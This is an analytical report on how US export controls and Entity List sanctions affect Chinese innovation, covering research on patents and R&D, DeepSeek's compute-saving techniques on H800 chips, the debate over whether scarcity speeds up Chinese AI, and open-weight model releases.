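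The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. After listing, sanctioned companies had fewer American inventors per patent and more from advanced Asian economies. Companies without earlier American partners filed more patents, mainly because more of them filed at least one in a given year. Losing contact with American researchers may do as much harm as losing American goods, but the two effects are hard to separate because companies with American partners may also have relied more on American parts.

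*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026), a study of publicly traded companies, likewise reports that innovation and profitability fell both at sanctioned companies and at companies that build on their technology.

Hayakawa and Yang measured research spending, which a company can change faster than its patent output. They matched publicly traded companies that were added to the list between 2018 and 2022 with similar ones that were not. R&D spending did not change significantly in the year of listing or the year after. Total assets fell by about 6%, while government subsidies rose by about 23%. The increase in subsidies went to companies whose licence applications faced a presumption of denial. Companies under the milder case-by-case policy built up inventory instead, perhaps in case the rules tightened. *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), the version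 published in *Economics & Politics*, reaches the same conclusions. However, one year is a short time to reorganise research, and a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that spending stayed the same.

Several other studies find that sanctioned companies innovate more:

- *Trading Quality for Quantity* (2025) examined 2,891 publicly traded manufacturers and found that invention patent applications rose by about 28% after listing.
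- Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, also found more applications, mostly at companies with strong competition and high costs.
- Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, matched sanctioned companies with similar ones, as Cao and colleagues did, but found that listing stimulates innovation.
- Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found higher R&D relative to assets, but little or no change in the number of patents, as Hayakawa and Yang report.

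*Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, by Yu, Wang and Zhang, may reconcile the two sets of results. Using data on publicly traded companies from 2010 to 2017, it found that export-control listing reduces innovation in the short term, because companies get worse imports, lose foreign business and cut research budgets. In the long run, listing pushes companies to spend more on R&D.

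| Study | Companies and years | Comparison group | Patents | R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Joined the list 2013–2019 | Matched companies in the same sector | −9.9%; −14.0% adjusted for quality | Not estimated |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturers and IT companies, 2015–2022 | Matched companies | Not estimated | No significant change in spending or in its ratio to assets |
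| *Trading Quality for Quantity* | Publicly traded manufacturers, 2015–2023 | All other publicly traded manufacturers | About +28% | Not a main outcome |
| Zhang and colleagues | Publicly traded companies, 2017–2022 | Other publicly traded companies | Up | Up relative to operating income |
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers, 2013–2022 | Unsanctioned manufacturers, without matching | Little or no change | Up relative to assets |

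### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring R&D as a share of assets or revenue. Suppose a company spends 10 on research and has assets of 100. If listing shrinks its assets to 64, the 36% fall that Albertson and colleagues found, the ratio rises from 10% to 15.6% with no new research. Even if the company cut its research budget to 7, the ratio would still rise to 10.9%. Ratios to revenue are more misleading. If revenue falls from 100 to 42, a constant research budget of 10 goes from 10% of revenue to almost 24%.

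Hayakawa and Yang make this argument against earlier studies, but their own data only partly support it. They found that assets fell by just 6%, which would raise a research-to-assets ratio of 10% to about 10.6%, and the fall was not statistically significant under a second method. They also note that Hu and colleagues found a significant rise in research spending itself in one estimate, though that estimate did not account for how Washington chooses companies. Shrinking assets can make research appear to rise, but nobody has shown that they explain all of the reported increases.

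Patent counts have a similar weakness. Chinese companies have long filed some patents to win subsidies or please officials, so more applications may not mean more invention. As a rough test of quality, *Trading Quality for Quantity* used the share of applications granted within 18 months, on the reasoning that a company with a valuable invention wants protection quickly. The average share is around 9%, and listing lowered it by 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points. An average company with 100 applications before listing would have had about 9 quick grants. After listing, with 128 applications and a share of about 5.3%, it would have about 7.

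Quick approval is an imperfect measure too, because the patent office gives priority to industries the government favours. The share fell mainly in fields outside industrial policy, so some of the decline may reflect the office's priorities. But Cao and colleagues, who measured quality by citations, also found that quality-adjusted patents fell more than the raw count. The studies also cover different types of patent. Liu and colleagues included utility patents, which Chinese examiners check less strictly than invention patents, and Cao and colleagues left them out. This can't fully explain why the results differ, since *Trading Quality for Quantity* counted only invention patents and still found an increase.

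The studies also differ in which companies they count as sanctioned. *Trading Quality for Quantity* includes the publicly traded subsidiaries and parents of companies on the list. The state aircraft maker AVIC was added in 2020, for example, and the study counts 14 of its affiliates as sanctioned. During those years, a listing did not automatically cover separate companies in the same group. An affiliate that could still buy American goods may have taken over research from a parent that couldn't, in which case the affiliate's patents would rise while the parent's fell.

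Washington's choice of targets also creates a bias. In the MITRE data, the average sanctioned company had about five times the revenue of the average unsanctioned one before its listing. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised companies were more likely to be added. If BIS picks companies that are already expanding their research, growth that would have happened anyway will look like an effect of the listing in a simple comparison. Matching listed companies with similar unlisted ones helps, and so does checking that the two groups followed similar trends before the listings, which *Trading Quality for Quantity* did. But Anwar and colleagues matched companies and found a rise where Cao and colleagues found a fall, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

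Unsanctioned companies are also an imperfect baseline, because sanctions affect them too. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers of a newly sanctioned company become more likely to drop other Chinese customers as well. The suppliers probably fear that those customers would pass the goods on to the sanctioned company. Suppose listing reduces a target's patents by 15% and those of its unsanctioned rivals by 5%. Comparing the two would show a loss of only 10 points, which understates the harm to the target and misses the harm to its rivals. Sometimes the comparison overstates the harm instead. If engineers leave a sanctioned company for an unsanctioned rival, the gap widens, although China as a whole may have lost little.

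These problems make it hard to tell how the Entity List affects research, but they don't explain why the 2007 rule seems to have stimulated it so much more. The most likely reason is that the 2007 rule restricted products, while the Entity List restricts companies. Under the 2007 rule, a Chinese importer lost some inputs but kept access to other American goods, and its rivals had the same trouble getting the controlled products. A company on the Entity List loses much more, while its Chinese rivals can keep buying from the United States and take its customers. Sales fell by 3.4% after the 2007 rule and by 58% after listing, which fits this explanation. A company that has lost most of its revenue has a strong reason to invent substitutes but much less money to develop them.

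The studies agree more about companies further up the supply chain. Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly in fields whose technology the sanctioned fields use. Han and colleagues found that companies in such fields became more productive and did more original research. They traced these links through patent citations, while Liu and colleagues used sales records, so the three studies don't measure quite the same thing, but each found more innovation upstream of the companies that a control hit. Crosignani and colleagues offer a plausible reason, which is that sanctioned companies replaced American suppliers with new Chinese ones, giving the new suppliers orders that would otherwise have gone abroad.

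### How far the results apply to AI labs

People often use this research to argue about AI chips. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, an article from a Washington think tank, cites a study of controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019, among other evidence, and concludes that American pressure appears to be speeding up Chinese innovation. That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows, even for the companies in the studies. R&D spending measures effort, and patents are at best a rough measure of results. Liu and colleagues say it remains to be examined whether the extra research led to lasting technological upgrading or large productivity gains. Han and colleagues found that Chinese companies in sectors more cut off from American technology patented more but became less productive and profitable, which they describe as reinventing the wheel.

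Patents are an even weaker measure of progress in AI models, because the number a lab files may not reflect how much its model has improved. The studies also compare Chinese companies with one another, so they can't show whether China gained on the United States. A study of AI developers' activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, is more directly relevant and belongs with the evidence on open-weight models.

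Like the chip controls, the 2007 controls restricted products for many Chinese buyers at once. But most of the goods controlled in 2007 were probably easier to replace than an advanced AI chip. Importers lost a little over half of their foreign supply of those goods but could still get the rest. Chinese AI chips are still too scarce and too weak to replace Nvidia's.

Chips also differ from most controlled goods in that AI labs need them to do research. A manufacturer that loses an imported component can still work on a substitute, but an AI lab usually has to train models on chips to test a new idea. A shortage therefore makes more efficient methods more valuable but also harder to find, and the 2007 results don't show which effect would be larger.

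The findings on suppliers are more relevant, because China's chipmakers are to AI labs what those suppliers were to importers. Restricting Nvidia's chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. But BIS now also restricts the tools and memory those chipmakers need, whereas in 2007 it was not trying to stop Chinese suppliers from making substitutes for every controlled good. The earlier studies therefore suggest that chip controls will increase Chinese efforts to build replacements, but are poor evidence that those efforts will succeed.

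Some results suggest that the labs would suffer less than the average sanctioned company. Cao and colleagues found smaller declines in patents at companies with large existing patent portfolios and in sectors where China was closer to the American level, so a strong lab near the frontier should cope better than a weak one. Some companies also differ sharply from the average. Huawei increased its research budget after its listing in 2019, even as its sales suffered. The leading AI labs may be exceptions too, in which case the average gain after 2007 and the average loss after listing would predict little about them.

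Timing also limits the comparison. After the 2007 rule, R&D rose within two years, and patenting was still higher six years later. That response is fast enough to matter for a chip industry that takes a decade to build. But Chinese AI models trail American ones by months, so a lab that loses chips today could fall well behind before any new domestic supplier is ready.

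## DeepSeek and the chip controls of 2022 and 2023

People who think restrictions speed up Chinese AI cite DeepSeek more than any other case. In December 2024 the company released DeepSeek-V3, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks, and reported a training cost of under $6 million. A month later it released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with results similar to OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. DeepSeek trained both models on a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. DeepSeek's engineers published detailed accounts of their training methods, so outsiders can check which ones compensated for the chip's weaknesses and which would have helped any lab.

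### The H800 and the gap in the 2022 rule

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) on data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both, so Nvidia made a version for China, the H800, that stayed under the limit on data exchange. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, which connects chips inside one server, from 900 to 400 GB/s. Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for AI. In the shorter number formats that AI uses, the H800 was as fast as the H100.

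Slow links between chips can delay training because a large model does not fit on one chip. Developers spread it over hundreds or thousands of chips, which pass intermediate results back and forth throughout training.

In October 2023 BIS stopped requiring a chip to exceed a data-exchange limit before it could be controlled. Arithmetic speed alone was now enough, so selling the H800 to China required a licence. Chinese companies kept the H800s they already had. V3 and R1 therefore show what a lab could do under the looser rule of 2022, with chips that had lost none of their arithmetic speed for AI. They are much weaker evidence about labs that can't get such chips.

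### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each token (a word or part of a word). In this design, called mixture of experts, most of the model consists of small networks, the experts. In each layer, a router scores 256 experts for the current token and picks eight, and another expert processes every token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, about a tenth of the 2,448 billion for Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

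DeepSeek also reduced the memory a model needs while answering. A model stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In a long conversation, these can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the keys and values into one short list of numbers per token and stores only that list. V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 52, so the same chips can serve more users.

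Most labs trained with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication with 8-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values. Engineers usually rescale a whole grid of numbers so that the largest fits, and a single extreme value can then shrink the others almost to zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale for each group of 128 intermediate results and each block of 128 by 128 parameters, so an extreme value could affect only its own group or block.

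The H800 also rounds too heavily when it adds many products of 8-bit numbers, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek's software moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the model's training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's.

The experts are on different servers, so each token's data has to travel to them and back. In V3's training, this took about as long as the arithmetic. If each took one second and they happened in turn, the chips would calculate only half the time. DeepSeek developed a scheduling method, DualPipe, that splits the work into pieces and has the chips calculate on one piece while the data for another is travelling. Both jobs would then finish in little more than one second. But this leaves up to 20 of the processing units on each chip moving data instead of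 calculating.

DeepSeek also restricted the router to sending each token to at most four servers. The links between servers carried 50 GB/s, about a quarter of what the H800's NVLink carried in one direction. Without the limit, a token with eight experts on eight servers would cross these slower links eight times. The limit halved that worst-case traffic, because NVLink passed the data on to any other chosen experts inside the same server.

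### What the reported cost covers

DeepSeek calculated its training costs by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The R1 figures come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero was an experimental version that learned to reason by trial and error, without first studying worked examples.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
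| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final training for use as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: preparing training examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Both models | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

The reported GPU hours are plausible. V3's main run would take 2,048 H800s about 54 days, and R1 cost so little because it started from V3. But the reported costs cover only the final runs. DeepSeek states that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. For R1, DeepSeek first tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of an R1-series model, whose own training probably isn't included in the 5,000 GPU hours for V3's last stage.

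A rental price also leaves out the cost of buying the chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei repeats a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, though he adds that nobody can be certain of it. At that price, about $20,000 a chip, the 2,048 H800s alone would have cost about $41 million. The $5.6 million is a fair measure of the training run's efficiency, but many people mistook it for the cost of building a company like DeepSeek.

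### Did the controls cause these advances?

A lab with a weakened chip can look for ways around the weakness, which at best restore the speed of an H100. It can also look for efficiency improvements that would help on any chip. The controls accelerated DeepSeek only if they led it to general improvements that it would otherwise have found later or not at all.

| Technique | Does it answer the H800's slower NVLink? | Earlier work that DeepSeek cites or built on |
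|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | No | Shazeer and colleagues, 2017 |
| Compressed attention memory | No | Methods that share keys and values between parts of the model |
| 8-bit training | No | Low-precision training from 2017 on, 8-bit formats from 2022 |
| Overlapping calculation and communication | Partly | Training schedules from 2018, 2021 and 2023 |
| At most four servers per token | Partly | A similar limit in DeepSeek-V2, 2024 |
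| Training without tensor parallelism | Yes | – |

DeepSeek's clearest response to the controls was to avoid tensor parallelism in training. Tensor parallelism splits each multiplication between several chips, which then have to exchange results almost constantly. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided it because it is inefficient over the H800's limited NVLink. To do without it, DeepSeek had to reduce the memory that training used, and it relied more on DualPipe. The controls probably shaped this part of the work.

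The limit of four servers is a less certain case. Zhao and colleagues present it as an adaptation to the H800, but it reduces traffic between servers, and the American rule did not slow those links. Passing data around inside a server would be even faster on an H100, so the same limit should be useful there too.

The techniques that saved the most arithmetic and memory had little to do with the H800's weakness, and the ideas behind several of them are older than the controls. Labs with unrestricted access to chips used them too. France's Mistral, for example, built its Mixtral models as mixtures of experts. DeepSeek improved on the earlier versions by using smaller, more numerous experts and by training in 8-bit precision at a scale that no open model had reached. Scarcity may have given it a stronger reason to do so. But any company that pays for chips saves money by training more efficiently,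 and DeepSeek had far less to spend than Google or Meta. A small lab would have felt much of the same pressure without export controls.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has supported both sides. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates a July 2024 interview in which he said the company studied new designs to build stronger models with limited resources. But he traced compressed attention to a young researcher who had reviewed how attention methods were evolving and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work. That sounds more like ordinary research than an emergency response to a chip ban, though a shortage may have made Liang more willing to fund it.

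In the same interview Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. If he was right, Chinese labs were still well behind in efficiency 21 months after the first controls. He takes a different view in a transcript of a 2026 investor meeting, translated by The Low Down, where he says Chinese labs have a cost advantage because American labs don't have to develop the ability to keep costs down. This is a plain statement of the scarcity argument from someone in a good position to judge it. However, he was seeking money from his audience, and he has not confirmed that the recording is genuine.

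Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, from November 2024, is the other case that people often cite. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) points out that, according to Tencent's documentation, the model was trained on the H20, the still weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. Hunyuan-Large nevertheless beat Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2 on several benchmarks. The paper puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which is generous, because by Nvidia's specifications it does only about 15% as much 16-bit arithmetic. It does have more memory than the usual H100 (96 gigabytes against 80).

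Gupta and colleagues used Tencent's published code to work out how it had built a strong model with weak chips. Tencent used a mixture of experts, a 16-bit number format from Google, Microsoft's DeepSpeed software for splitting a model across chips, and an Nvidia feature that lets chips read one another's memory directly. This supports the paper's argument that better software weakens controls on hardware, but it is poor evidence that the controls produced new methods, since American companies had developed and released most of the tools. Gupta and colleagues compare Tencent with American university labs, which use similar methods because they can't afford the best chips.

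DeepSeek's papers also show how the controls limited it. The network it built for V3 could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" held the number to just over 2,000. With eight times as many chips working equally well, DeepSeek could have finished V3's main training run in about a week, or used eight times the compute in the same 54 days. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that bans on advanced chips were. His account is evidence against the view that the shortage helped the company.

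DeepSeek cannot be compared before and after the controls, because it was founded in 2023 and has always worked under them. One lab's papers also cannot show whether Chinese labs in general turned towards efficiency. Counts of Chinese research papers on efficiency are better evidence for that.

### The argument of January 2025

Amodei and Brookings, a Washington think tank, drew opposite conclusions within days of R1's release. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress. It reasoned that engineers who can always get more chips feel less pressure to use them well, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they couldn't succeed just by using more chips. Brookings also warned that China would one day make its own leading chips and then have both plenty of compute and the more efficient methods.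 Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says donations do not influence its findings.

Amodei, who heads Anthropic and so competes with DeepSeek, replied that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. His argument has numbers in it, so it's possible to check:

- The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year.
- When Amodei wrote, in late January 2025, nine to twelve months had passed since Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. An equally good model should therefore have cost three to four times less by then.
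- V3 was not as good as Sonnet, and Amodei valued the difference at another factor of two. A cost about eight times lower would therefore have been normal.

If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, V3's reported cost was 5.4 times lower, which is no better than the trend. But this conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold figure, which Amodei calls a guess. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, a model as good as V3 should have been only 3.0 to 3.4 times cheaper than Sonnet after the same nine to twelve months, and V3 would be ahead of the trend. The older figure is probably too low, because it leaves out hardware gains and progress seems to have sped up since. Still, the claim that V3 was merely on trend is less certain than Amodei made it sound.

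Even if V3 was exactly on trend, the controls could have had an effect, because DeepSeek might have done worse without the pressure or better with more chips. Amodei said that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, and credited its talented engineers and its moderate-to-large stock of chips. Brookings did not estimate how fast American labs were becoming more efficient, so it couldn't show that scarcity had made DeepSeek improve faster than they did.

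Amodei's other argument doesn't depend on what caused V3. When training gets cheaper, he wrote, labs spend as much as before or more and build a better model. Efficient methods therefore make each chip more valuable, and American labs, which have more chips, can use the same methods. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027, and thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them.

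### How much efficiency would have to grow

The disagreement comes down to how two growth rates combine. A lab's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by how efficiently it uses it:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

Suppose that without controls a Chinese lab's physical compute would grow 4-fold a year and its efficiency 3-fold, so that its effective compute would grow 4 × 3 = 12-fold. If controls cut the growth in physical compute to 2.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow 12 / 2.5 = 4.8-fold a year to keep up the old pace. Even if the shortage raised efficiency growth to 4-fold, effective compute would grow only 10-fold, so the controls would have slowed the lab despite making it more efficient.

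Now suppose the Chinese lab does achieve 4.8-fold growth in efficiency. Suppose also that American labs increase their compute 4-fold and their own efficiency 3-fold, and can adopt any extra efficiency gains the Chinese lab discovers. Both sides start with an effective compute of 1.

| After | Chinese lab | American labs, no copying | American labs, copying after a year | American labs, copying at once |
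|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 12 | 12 | 19 |
| 2 years | 144 | 144 | 230 | 369 |
| 3 years | 1,728 | 1,728 | 4,424 | 7,078 |

The Chinese lab keeps pace if American labs never copy its efficiency gains. If they copy each gain after a year, it keeps pace only for the first year, because its efficiency lead never exceeds one year of gains while its disadvantage in chips keeps compounding. After three years, the American labs have 2.6 times its effective compute, or 4.1 times if they copy each gain immediately.

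Those ratios make the differences in capability sound larger than they would be. Amodei illustrates the usual pattern with a model that solves 20% of a set of coding tasks for $1 million, 40% for $10 million and 60% for $100 million, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. On that curve, 4.1 times the effective compute would add about 12 points. That lead is noticeable but not overwhelming, and a Chinese lab could offset part of it with better data.

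How much American labs gain from copying depends on what Chinese labs publish. DeepSeek has published a great deal, including the code for several of its methods. The leading American labs publish less, so the exchange may favour them. But DeepSeek has borrowed methods too. Its newer models use Muon, a training method that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, and a small change to attention for which DeepSeek cites OpenAI.

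The calculation also assumes that compute and efficiency are independent, which they may not be. Zhao and colleagues describe testing each method on small models before a single full-sized run, because testing everything at full size would have cost too much. They tested 8-bit training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, which already takes a lot of chips. If a compute shortage slowed such testing enough that efficiency grew only 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 6-fold, half the original rate. Liang told investors that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips, so he would probably expect a smaller loss.

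### What the V4 generation has shown

DeepSeek released its next major generation of models in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the parameters used per token multiplied by the number of tokens. By that measure, V4-Pro took (49 × 33) / (37 × 14.8) ≈ 3 times as much compute as V3, which came out 16 months earlier. That is growth of about 2.2 times per year. The estimate is rough and leaves out much of the later training, but it is well below the fourfold growth in the example above, as one would expect from a lab that is short of chips.

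V4's main advance is in handling long texts. In ordinary attention, a model compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. V4 merges groups of earlier tokens into single entries. In some layers it then compares the current token only with the most relevant entries, and in others it merges much larger groups and compares the token with all the entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per new token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, and 10% of the attention memory. V4-Flash, a smaller model, needs 10% of the arithmetic and 7% of the memory.

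This is a large gain from a lab under export controls, but DeepSeek's stated reason for pursuing it applies to any lab. Reasoning models and agents produce very long texts, and the compute needed for attention limits how far anyone can develop them.

The hardware side of V4 fits the scarcity argument better. DeepSeek calculated how fast the links between chips must be to avoid slowing the model down. Sending a token to an expert and back moves 3h bytes, and processing it there takes 6hd operations, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and d is the width of the expert. That is 6hd / 3h = 2d operations per byte, or 6,144 for V4-Pro. Each GB/s of link speed is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and a faster link brings little benefit. DeepSeek tested software that overlaps this communication with computation on both Nvidia and Huawei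 chips, and it ran ordinary workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the overlap. Methods like this weaken any control that works by slowing the links between chips, as the 2022 rule did.

DeepSeek also removed the limit on how many servers a token's experts could occupy, and redesigned how it divides work among chips to keep training efficient. That limit, one of the best-known adaptations to the H800, therefore lasted for a single generation. DeepSeek went further with two techniques that have little to do with the H800's weakness. Compressed memory led to still shorter attention memory, and 8-bit arithmetic led to 4-bit storage for the experts.

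With V4, DeepSeek still trailed the American frontier. The company estimates that V4-Pro is about three to six months behind in reasoning, and CAISI put the overall lag at about eight months. Amodei had judged V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. By the two American estimates, both from people with a stake in the controls, DeepSeek's position hardly changed between V3 and V4. That is less progress than Brookings' argument would suggest, but DeepSeek also didn't fall steadily further behind, which is what the sum would predict if American labs had copied its methods and kept their advantage in chips.

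DeepSeek still wants more compute. Fortune (2026) reported in July that it was raising money for an expansion that includes computing capacity, two years after Liang had said he had no such plans. The leaked accounts of his meeting with investors make it harder to tell how much the controls hold him back. In the transcript, he attributes the remaining gap in the later stages of training mainly to high-quality labelled data, and says the bottleneck there is time rather than money or chips. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he also said that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its bigger rivals did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If that is true, DeepSeek has been working under a looser limit than the rules suggest, and its models are weaker evidence of what a lab can do without American chips.

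## Open-weight models as a response to restrictions

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai let anyone download their leading models, while the leading American labs keep theirs closed. Some observers think this openness is a response to American restrictions, and that it has made Chinese AI stronger. A shortage of chips gives a lab good reasons to publish its weights, but labs with free access to chips have published theirs too. The main statistical study of the question can't separate a reaction to export controls from the general rush into AI.

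### What a lab short of chips gains

A closed model runs only on chips that its developer owns or rents, so each new customer leaves fewer chips for research and training. Once a lab publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips and charge for it. Companies outside China can do this with Nvidia chips that a Chinese lab can't buy. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips and would need 6,000 to serve everyone who wants its model. That would leave 4,000 for training, or 7,000 if outside companies served half of those customers.

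There are many such companies. OpenRouter gives software developers access to many labs' models through a single connection, and its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that 131 companies run models for its customers, up from 78 a year earlier. However, a lab usually earns nothing from customers who use its model through another company, and when several companies offer the same model, they push its price down towards the cost of running it. Publishing weights therefore eases a chip shortage at the expense of revenue, which suits a lab with rich backers better than one that depends on sales.

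Outside developers may also improve the model by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further for a particular task. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared 189 official releases of Chinese and American open-weight models with 1,792 versions that other developers made from them. Among small, medium and large models, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones on standard tests. Part of this advantage comes from selection, since the best of many attempts will look good even if the average attempt brings no improvement. The advantage was also smallest for large models, so a lab at the frontier probably gains least.

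Open-weight models also give users a tool that no foreign company or government can take away. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a company that hosts a model can cut off its users, but nobody can recall parameters that others have already copied. This became a selling point in June 2026, when Washington's directive led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any company in any country could download and run it. They call the release a response to the directive. Z.ai can't have trained the model in a day, so the directive can have affected only the timing and the advertising.

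With the largest models, this kind of independence is mostly available to governments and large companies. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 17 H100s. Smaller open models need far less hardware. Some countries already build on Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, both of which use Alibaba's Qwen.

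### Motives that would exist anyway

Meta could buy any chip it wanted when it published the Llama models. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 letter as one of the clearest explanations of why Meta published them. Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. A company that earns its money elsewhere can afford to give models away, and may sell more of its main product as a result. For example, Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Alibaba rents them computing power.

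A lab that is behind has a further motive to release its weights. Few foreign customers will pay a little-known company for a model that trails the best by several months, and many would rather not send their data to China. Free weights that they can run on their own machines address both objections. Restrictions may be one reason Chinese labs are behind, but any latecomer would face the same problem.

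The Chinese government's support for open source is also older than the chip controls. Jin and colleagues trace it to the 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy and the 2021 14th Five-Year Plan. They also report that Z.ai and Moonshot used to mix open and closed releases and have since become more open. That change came after the controls, but also after DeepSeek had shown how much attention an open model could win.

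### Copying of AI code after American policy changes

Jin and colleagues tried to measure the response more directly, using records from the code-sharing site GitHub. Programmers who want to use or change someone else's project can "fork" it, which copies it to their own account. If American restrictions push Chinese developers towards open AI, forks of AI projects should rise more in China than in the United States after a new restriction.

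The study covers about five weeks around each of four American policy events and compares each week's forks per project with those in the week before the event. Across the four events, weekly forks of projects related to large language models rose by 0.143 per project in the series that the study associates with China, and by 0.012 in the American series. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks. It was largest around the rules that directly restricted advanced chips, as one would expect if the rules caused it.

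The weakest part of the design is how it identifies Chinese developers. It counts every fork made between hours 0 and 17 of the day as Chinese and every fork made between hours 18 and 23 as American. GitHub's timestamps are normally in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If the study used UTC, its Chinese series would run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, which covers nearly all of China's waking hours but also the whole European and Indian working day and mornings and evenings in New York. The American series would cover mostly the American afternoon.

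The two series also differ in length, with the Chinese one covering 18 hours of the day and the American one 6. Suppose the total rise of 0.155 had been spread evenly over the day, with no effect specific to China. If both series track the same projects, the Chinese one would have risen by 0.116 and the American one by 0.039. The difference in length alone would then produce a gap of almost 0.08, more than half of the gap the study found. The rest could come from China, but it could equally come from Europe or India, where interest in AI was also growing.

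The choice of events causes further trouble, because other things happened at about the same time:

| Event | What it did | What else could have changed forking |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2022 | CHIPS and Science Act, mainly subsidies for American chip plants | Release of the image generator Stable Diffusion on 22 August |
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and tools | China's National Day holiday, 1 to 7 October |
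| 17 October 2023 | First expansion of the controls | Zhipu's release of the open model ChatGLM3 on 27 October |
| 2 December 2024 | Second expansion of the controls | DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December; Christmas in the United States |

The CHIPS Act did little to restrict what Chinese developers could use, so it is an odd test of how they respond to restrictions. The week before the October 2022 controls was a Chinese public holiday, so forking would probably have picked up afterwards anyway. Many of the forks in late December 2024 may have come from programmers who wanted to try DeepSeek's new model.

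Jin and colleagues partly address this with a comparison group of projects unrelated to language models, which should remove most of the effect of a holiday. They plot the result, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 don't include this correction. The comparison also can't remove the effect of a popular new AI model, which draws people to AI projects in particular. Repeating the calculation for weeks with no policy event would be a useful further check. If the Chinese series usually rose faster in those years, the events would explain little.

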